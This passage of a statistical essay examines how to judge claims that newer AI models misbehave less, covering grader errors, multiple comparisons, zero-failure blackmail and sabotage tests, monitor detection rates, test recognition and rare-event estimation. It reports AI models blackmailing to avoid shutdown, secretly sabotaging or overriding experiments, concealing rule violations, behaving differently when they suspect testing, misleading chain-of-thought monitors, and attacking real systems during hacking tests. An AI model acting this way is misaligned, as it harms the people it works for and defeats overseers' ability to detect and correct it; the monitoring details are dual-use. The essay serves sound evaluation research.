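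The simulations provide a way to measure this effect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own. With the same model and simulated environment, the two rates in the worst category differed by a factor of about 2.5. Some of that gap is sampling noise, but a change in what people ask for can apparently move a rate as much as most changes of model do.

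OpenAI also revises the system prompt, the instructions it places before every ChatGPT conversation, while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues name these revisions as one reason why rates vary within a deployment. A fall caused by a revised prompt is real for users, but it should not be credited to the new model.

The cleanest way to rule out changes in users is to have both models answer the same requests. For violent wrongdoing, the simulated rate fell 45%, from 26.1 for GPT-5 to 14.3 for GPT-5.1, and the measured rate fell 44%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the simulated rate fell 39% and the measured rate fell 36%. If both models in each pair answered the same old conversations, as the method implies, changes in users can't explain these declines, so they are better evidence that the models improved than the p-value of 4 × 10^(−7).

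The simulation predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it rose. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 6.2 in the comparison with GPT-5.1 and 26.2 in the comparison with GPT-5.4. In runs of 100,000 replies, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large for the same model. Something other than the model must have differed between the two runs, whether the conversations or the way OpenAI ran the simulation.

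A company could also assign users at random to the old and new models during the same weeks. Both models would then have a similar mix of users, during the same news events and season. The requests to each model could still differ, because users may change what they ask if a model refuses them.

### Errors by the grader

The measured rate is the rate of flagged replies, and the grader makes two kinds of mistake. Let r be the true rate, s the share of true misbehaviours that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

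measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

which is very nearly s × r + f, because r is tiny. If there are no false flags and s is the same for both models, s cancels out of the rate ratio and the missed cases do no harm to the comparison. False flags don't cancel. When misbehaviour is this rare, even a superb grader can produce more false flags than true ones. Flagging one harmless reply in 10,000 by mistake would add 10 per 100,000 to every rate, almost twice GPT-5's whole self-harm rate.

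False flags at a constant rate make a percentage decline look smaller than it is. The grader flagged self-harm 5.6 times per 100,000 for GPT-5 and 3.7 times for GPT-5.4, a fall of 34%. If 2 flags per 100,000 were mistakes for each model, the true rates would be 3.6 and 1.7, a fall of 53%. But if the grader made 3 mistakes per 100,000 on GPT-5 and 1 on GPT-5.4, the true rates would be 2.6 and 2.7, and the whole decline would come from the grader making fewer mistakes on GPT-5.4.

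OpenAI has found signs of both problems in its tests of GPT-5.5. On challenging prompts about hate, the share of acceptable replies dropped from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. The drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. GPT-5.5 also seemed to fabricate facts more often. OpenAI suspects that the software that strips personal details from conversations creates false flags in this category, possibly more for one model than the other.

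Grading also changes over time. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI had to recalculate GPT-5's scores on the challenging prompts because its graders had changed since the model's release. On prompts about hate, the GPT-5.4 system card, as cited by Williams and colleagues, shows the rate of unsafe replies rising from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 system card, published weeks later, shows it falling from 7.3% to 5.7% for the same two models. OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of each older model and that scores vary somewhat, so the difference may not come from the grader. Whatever the cause, a reported decline is weak evidence of improvement if repeating the measurement reverses it.

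Williams and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader for all four models. But for several kinds of dishonesty, the grader looks for an admission in the model's chain of thought, so a newer model that writes less revealing reasoning would appear more honest. Sheahan and Carroll tested how much the grader depends on this evidence by hiding the chain of thought. The average error of their forecasts for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

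They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. When they replaced the grader with o3, an older OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs among 15 models changed order. This is more reassuring about the models' ranking than about the rates themselves, and two graders from the same company may share a bias.

Checking for false flags takes little work, because people only need to read the flagged replies, which would number a few dozen for self-harm under GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Missed cases are much harder to find. If someone reads 1,000 unflagged replies and finds no misbehaviour, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as about 300 per 100,000 by the rule of three, more than fifty times GPT-5's measured rate for self-harm.

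### Three false alarms in sixty comparisons

Twenty categories and four models give 60 comparisons between successive models. If no true rate had changed, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still be expected to produce about three false claims of decline. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 95%. Someone who reports only the categories that improved will therefore nearly always have a decline to report, even if no true rate has changed.

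The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, used earlier for the mining record. It requires a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, for each of the 60 comparisons. This keeps the chance of making any false claim to at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent, but the stricter threshold reduces power. By the square-root formula, detecting a halving with 80% power now requires about 92 events in the older cohort, compared with 36 for a single test.

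The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false claims among those made. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the j-th with 0.05 × j/m, finds the last one below its threshold, and accepts the corresponding claim and all those before it. The guarantee holds for independent comparisons and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Nine categories have rates for every model, which gives 27 comparisons. With the stated sample sizes, six of them show a decline with a one-sided p-value below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce one or two.

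| Category and models | Approximate events | One-sided p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 76, then 36 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 70, then 39 | 0.0019 | 0.0037 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 50, then 111 (in 3.5 times as many replies) | 0.0059 | 0.0056 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 47, then 26 | 0.0096 | 0.0074 |
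| Sexual content, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 139, then 106 | 0.020 | 0.0093 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 141, then 112 | 0.039 | 0.011 |

The first two declines are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and the third narrowly misses. The Bonferroni threshold for 27 comparisons is 0.00185, so only the first decline passes. The second has an unrounded p-value of 0.00193, just above the threshold. These near misses shouldn't be taken seriously because the counts are reconstructed. The clearest decline, in hate, was short-lived. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, fell under GPT-5.2, and rose again to 39.0 under GPT-5.4.

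Neither procedure corrects for overdispersion, which makes all six p-values too small. If φ were 4, only the decline in hate would still have an ordinary p-value below 0.05 (about 0.03), and it would fail both corrections. Drift also makes false alarms occur together, since a change in the mix of users can lower several rates at once. The six apparent declines may therefore provide much less evidence than six independent declines would.

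A developer can avoid most of this loss of power by naming one or two categories before the new model's release and testing only those at the full 5% level. Williams and colleagues registered their categories, sampling period and tests before seeing GPT-5.4's results. They did this to test forecasts, but the same kind of registration would work for a claim that a particular misbehaviour has become rarer.

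## When tests of a newer AI model find no failures

In most categories, each GPT-5 model produced at least a few failures. Some tests of newer models find none, and developers then report that a type of failure has practically disappeared. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made two such claims. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Agentic misalignment means that a model working as an agent, with access to tools such as email, acts against the people it works for. The second claim is that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, almost never covers up its own rule violations.

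### Blackmail tests with an unknown number of trials

The best-known test of agentic misalignment places a model in a fictional company, where it learns from emails that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

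Leike doesn't say how many trials "essentially 0" is based on. If the newer model still fails at the older model's rate, p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many trials without a failure would bring this chance below 5%.

| Older failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to exclude it |
|---|---|
| 96% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
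| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

A single run without blackmail would be enough to reject a rate of 96% at the 5% level, so sampling noise can't explain the fall from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, however few trials Anthropic ran. The number of trials matters for how close to zero the new rate is. By the rule of three, 100 runs without blackmail would put the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3%. The number of trials also matters for detecting any further improvement after Sonnet 4.5. If two successive models both have no failures, the conditional test has no events to divide between them, and the data are compatible with any rate ratio.

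The table treats the older rate as known. When both rates come from small tests and failures are common, Fisher's exact test is the right test to use. Like the conditional test, it fixes the total number of failures, but it also accounts for each run failing at most once. If y of n older runs failed and none of n newer ones did, the one-sided p-value is the number of ways to choose y runs from the older n, divided by the number of ways to choose y from all 2n. With 20 runs of each model, 4 older failures and no newer ones give 4,845/91,390, or 0.053. So even when the older model fails in a fifth of its runs, the absence of failures in the newer model may still be luck.

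Tests of this size are common. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 20 simulations per model of a scenario in which an AI agent objects to an experiment it has to carry out. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one, and the other ten models never did. For each of those ten, the 95% upper bound on the sabotage rate is 14%. Pooling their 200 runs would lower the bound to 1.5%, but that bound would apply only to the average rate across the ten models. The difference between Gemini's 11 cases and another model's zero has a p-value below 0.0001, while the difference between Kimi's one case and zero has a p-value of 0.5.

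Runs of the same scenario are also not independent trials of how a model behaves in general. Anthropic's expanded version of the blackmail test consists of many variants of three basic stories. Suppose each story had 1,000 runs and the results within a story had a correlation of ρ = 0.1. The effective number of trials would be roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total and m the number of runs per story. Here it is 3,000/100.9, or about 30. More runs of the same three stories would hardly raise it, but more stories would.

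Lynch and colleagues' results show that failure rates can depend heavily on the test scenario. In theirs, several Claude models released after Sonnet 4.5 stopped or altered the experiment without permission, although they told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Models with a near-zero rate of blackmail still overrode the people in charge in another way.

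The fall from 13 to 2 has a p-value of 0.0004, but it is still uncertain evidence that the newer model is better. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by repeatedly adjusting it until certain models, mainly Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, misbehaved. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found the version that would make it misbehave. A scenario chosen because older models fail in it is a biased baseline, as the violent years before 1945 are in the record of wars.

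### Cover-ups in Claude Code

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two rates for cover-ups, in which the model did something it seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model did this in less than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found none for the final version.

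A transcript can contain many interactions, so the two rates are not directly comparable, and their stated limits differ by a factor of ten. The card's introduction to these incidents gives no total for transcripts or interactions, but we can calculate an upper bound by assuming a number of cases. If monitoring found two cases at a rate just below one in a million, it covered slightly more than two million transcripts, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of such cases is about 3.1 per million. With ten cases in ten million transcripts, the bound would be 1.7 per million. "Below one in a million" describes the observed rate, and the true rate could be higher.

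The absence of cases in the final version is weak evidence that it improved. At a true rate of one per million, a million transcripts would contain no cover-up 37% of the time, and excluding that rate would take three million transcripts without one. Anthropic first made an early version widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the card on 7 April, so all versions together had six weeks of use, and the final version had less. The card describes three cover-ups. If these were the only ones and the final version accounted for a third of the transcripts, the conditional test would give a p-value of (2/3)³, or 0.30. For a p-value of 0.05, the final version would need 1.7 times as many transcripts as all the earlier ones combined.

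A broader category provides better evidence. Anthropic counted "a few dozen" significant incidents of all kinds in internal use, including leaks of internal material and searches for passwords, nearly all from earlier versions. If there were 30 incidents, 2 of them from the final version, and that version again accounted for a third of the use, the p-value would be about 0.0007. The cover-ups are more worrying, but they are too rare to show on their own that the changes in training worked.

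### Failures that the monitor misses

All these bounds assume that someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches each failure with probability s, the rate of caught failures is s times the true rate, as it was for OpenAI's grader. When the monitor catches none in n trials, the rule of three therefore puts the upper bound on the true rate at

3 / (s × n)

A monitor that catches half of all failures doubles the bound.

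The probability s is the product of the probabilities at each stage of monitoring, because a failure must get through every stage to be detected. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes monitoring that covers most of the traffic from the most common programming tools but only small samples of some other traffic. In one test, a monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples of dangerous reasoning. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic, or 12,000 replies per million, but people review only about 50 cases a week, so software discards nearly all the flags before anyone sees them. If monitoring covered half the traffic, flagged 72% of the failures there and kept 80% of those through the later stages, s would be 0.29 and the bound would rise from 3/n to 10.4/n.

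One can measure s by giving the monitor known failures and counting how many it catches, but small tests leave s almost as uncertain as the rate itself. One monitor caught 5 of 7 real transcripts that Anthropic had selected for recklessness or security risk, which gives an exact interval for s of 29% to 96%. Another caught all three models that researchers had trained to misbehave, which shows only that s is above 37%, with 95% confidence.

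The formula also holds only if the monitor misses failures at random. During a three-week exercise, a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a way to misbehave that the monitor almost never caught. For failures of that kind, s is close to zero, so no number of clean transcripts can set a useful upper limit on their rate. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses unaided.

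### OpenAI's threshold for unknown failures

A new model may have a type of failure that nobody has thought to count. Before examining GPT-5.4's conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated how common an unknown type of failure would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten unknown types. The calculation takes three steps.

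1. Apply the Bonferroni correction for ten types, which leaves a 0.5% risk of error for each.
2. Find the expected count μ at which the probability of fewer than ten occurrences is 0.5%. With Poisson probabilities, this means solving Σ e^(−μ) μ^k / k! = 0.005, where the sum runs from k = 0 to 9. The answer is μ = 20.0.
3. Divide by the sample of about 700,000 replies. The threshold is 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

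The table shows how much each requirement adds.

| What the audit requires | Expected occurrences needed | Lowest detectable rate |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence of one type | 3.0 | 0.0004% |
| Ten occurrences of one type | 15.7 | 0.0022% |
| Ten occurrences, allowing for ten types | 20.0 | 0.0029% |

Sheahan and Carroll give almost the same limit, 0.003%, for a sample of only 100,000 replies, because they require just one occurrence. An auditor looking for something unfamiliar may not recognise it from one example, so requiring more than one is sensible.

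The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type of misbehaviour. This supports the claim that none was more common than one in 35,000, provided that ten occurrences are enough for the audit to notice. If the auditor overlooked half the occurrences and still needed to see ten, that threshold would double. The audit's sensitivity has been tested on only one real new misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which a retrospective audit of GPT-5.1 would have caught before release. But that failure is common, occurring 35 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, which is twelve times the threshold.

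A threshold of one in 35,000 would still allow about 70,000 failures a day across 2.5 billion messages, the daily figure for ChatGPT that Liu, Didier and colleagues cite in a paper on rare outputs. The audit also can't show a decline, because nobody has measured the older model's rate for a type of failure that was unknown. Once the auditor has identified and defined the type, researchers can count it in both models and apply the conditional test.

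### Estimating rates too low to sample

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing even one case is about 10%. Several methods are designed to estimate such rates without collecting tens of millions of conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a language model's replies are random. A request that gets a safe reply once might get a dangerous one if it is sent a thousand times. They call the probability that a request produces the failure the request's elicitation probability, p. Unlike a record of failures, p distinguishes a request with a small chance of producing the failure from one with almost no chance, even if neither has produced it yet.

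Their forecast concerns the most dangerous requests, and it works as follows.

1. Estimate p for a sample of requests, say 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. The score that only one request in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

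The straight line implies that −log p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p drops from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 requests should succeed about 1.7% of the time.

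Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

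The method can compare two models even if neither has failed, since both have elicitation probabilities. Giving both models the same requests should cancel some of the error, but the errors are so large that an apparent fall of less than about tenfold is weak evidence of a real one. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers, that the tail follows a straight line, and that the sample is large enough to reach that tail. If a newer model has learned to refuse the test requests but is still vulnerable to unusual ones, the last assumption would be false and the model would appear safer than it is.

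*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate for one fixed request by focusing on partial answers that seem likely to fail. The model begins many answers at once, each with equal weight. At intervals the method pauses, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to fail, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It copies answers in small groups and drops some in large ones, but keeps the total weight of each group the same. The estimate is the combined weight of the finished answers that fail.

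Suppose that 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous, so their group has a total weight of 0.02. If the method continues 50 answers from each group, each answer in the dangerous group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of these end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would have continued only two dangerous answers and most likely produced no failures.

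Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups. In their experiments on several safety tasks, with small and large models, the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. Because good groups make the estimate more precise, they form the groups using the model's internal activations, which contain early signs of how an answer will turn out. If the groups are uninformative, a run can still miss every failure and return an estimate of zero. The rule of three doesn't apply to that zero because copied answers are not independent trials.

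Repeating the whole procedure gives a standard error, which makes it possible to compare two models. Suppose the older model's rate is 8 per million with a standard error of 25%, and the newer model's rate is 2 per million with a standard error of 50%. The logarithm of the rate ratio is −1.39, its standard error is about √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56, and the one-sided p-value is roughly 0.007. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million answers from each model to detect such a fall reliably, by the square-root formula for power. This result holds for a single request, so a claim about deployment would require repeating the procedure for a representative sample of requests.

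Liu and colleagues contrast their approach with the one in *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which generates answers from an altered distribution, called a proposal, in which the failure is more common. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each failing answer x by p₀(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. A failing answer that the proposal makes a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction works only if the proposal can produce every kind of failure that the original model can, and finding a good proposal takes extra training or search. This method can compare two models if each has a suitable proposal. A proposal built around the older model's failures might rarely produce the newer model's, and the newer model would then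 seem to have improved.

### Models that recognise tests

A newer model may fail less often in tests because it recognises them. If it never fails when it recognises a test, and it fails to recognise a share u of the n tests, only u × n tests provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The upper bound on its failure rate there becomes 3/(u × n), or 3/(s × u × n) if the monitor catches only a share s of failures. If the model completes 1,000 tests without a detected failure but recognises all but 5% of them as tests, the bound is 6% instead of 0.3%, assuming a perfect monitor.

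For a model's recognition of tests to lower its blackmail rate from 96% to below 1% on its own, the model would have to recognize about 99% of the tests. That is possible. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But recognizing a test when asked doesn't prove that a model thinks about being tested unprompted or behaves differently as a result. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations.

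Anthropic's own tests give reason to doubt near-zero failure rates. The company did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the expanded blackmail tests because that model, like Sonnet 4.5, often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Leike's near-zero rates begin with Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, that model reached its near-zero blackmail rate through training on artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A model trained on material so similar to the test may have learned little more than how to act in such scenarios.

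Leike replies that recognising tests plays a minor role in the overall improvement. During the development of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some training data that had made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested. The final model suspected tests less and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if suspicion had been preventing misbehaviour. Leike adds that other tests and users' impressions support this view, but he makes no claim about other companies' models.

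The *Alignment Risk Update* reports a more direct experiment. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Mythos Preview that corresponds to recognising a test, then measured the model's behaviour again. Misuse and obedience to harmful instructions increased modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Because the experiment changes the suspected cause and keeps the test the same, it is the best evidence against the rival explanation that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, nobody has shown that the suppression would expose a model that did this.

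*Teaching Claude why* also reports that training doesn't have to imitate the test. Anthropic trained a model on examples in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. This model improved as much on the blackmail test as one trained on examples resembling the test, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on a broader assessment. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside study of 22 models from nine developers in scenarios of blackmail, espionage and murder, concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have largely eliminated such behaviour from their latest models. A comment below it acknowledges that these models also seem very good at detecting tests.

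Some tests give a model no clue that they are tests, since the same situation could easily arise in ordinary use. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* includes this argument and a strong reply. A model trying to avoid detection would misbehave only when it was very confident that it was not being tested. It could wait, because real use offers far more opportunities than tests do. When unsure, it would behave well, so even a perfectly realistic test would find no failures.

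An audit can miss a failure that occurs only under rare conditions. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to put faults into computer code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit didn't detect this behaviour, although audits had detected the misaligned models in earlier exercises of this kind. Monitoring of real use did flag it, which is a reason to search records of real use as well as run tests.

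Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to establish a difference, but they show no sign that the model sabotaged the experiment less often when it suspected a test.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

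In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

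Anthropic found the first three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found only when they gathered records for METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

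The first search therefore found three of at least four incidents, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The second found all four, which shows only that its detection rate is above 47%. Even 47% is generous, because Anthropic designed the second search with those four incidents in mind.

The 481 million transcripts are also the wrong measure of exposure, because most of them gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone. The first search found three incidents involving six runs, or one run per 23,500 transcripts. The larger set added one incident and one run, for a total of seven runs, or one per 69 million transcripts. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,900 even though the events were almost the same. A useful rate would divide the seven runs by the number of hacking tests in which the internet was accidentally open. A newer model with no such incidents is not necessarily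 safer, because Anthropic has since secured its test environments and the model may have had no internet access.

The search still revealed a gap in Anthropic's testing. Before these incidents, the company had never run a hacking test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so clean results in its earlier tests didn't cover that case. Closer study of the records also showed that Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This corrected the company's July explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be simulated. In these incidents, models behaved worse when they claimed to be in a test.

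Anthropic ran newly designed chain-of-thought monitors on the records of the incidents. They caught the others but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. If newer models argue more persuasively, s could fall from one generation to the next, making failures appear to decline.

Anthropic had no natural events to compare, so it recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That difference would be significant even with ten runs of each, since Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035 for 8 failures against 3. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It remains unknown how often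 they would attack a real system that they mistook for a simulation.
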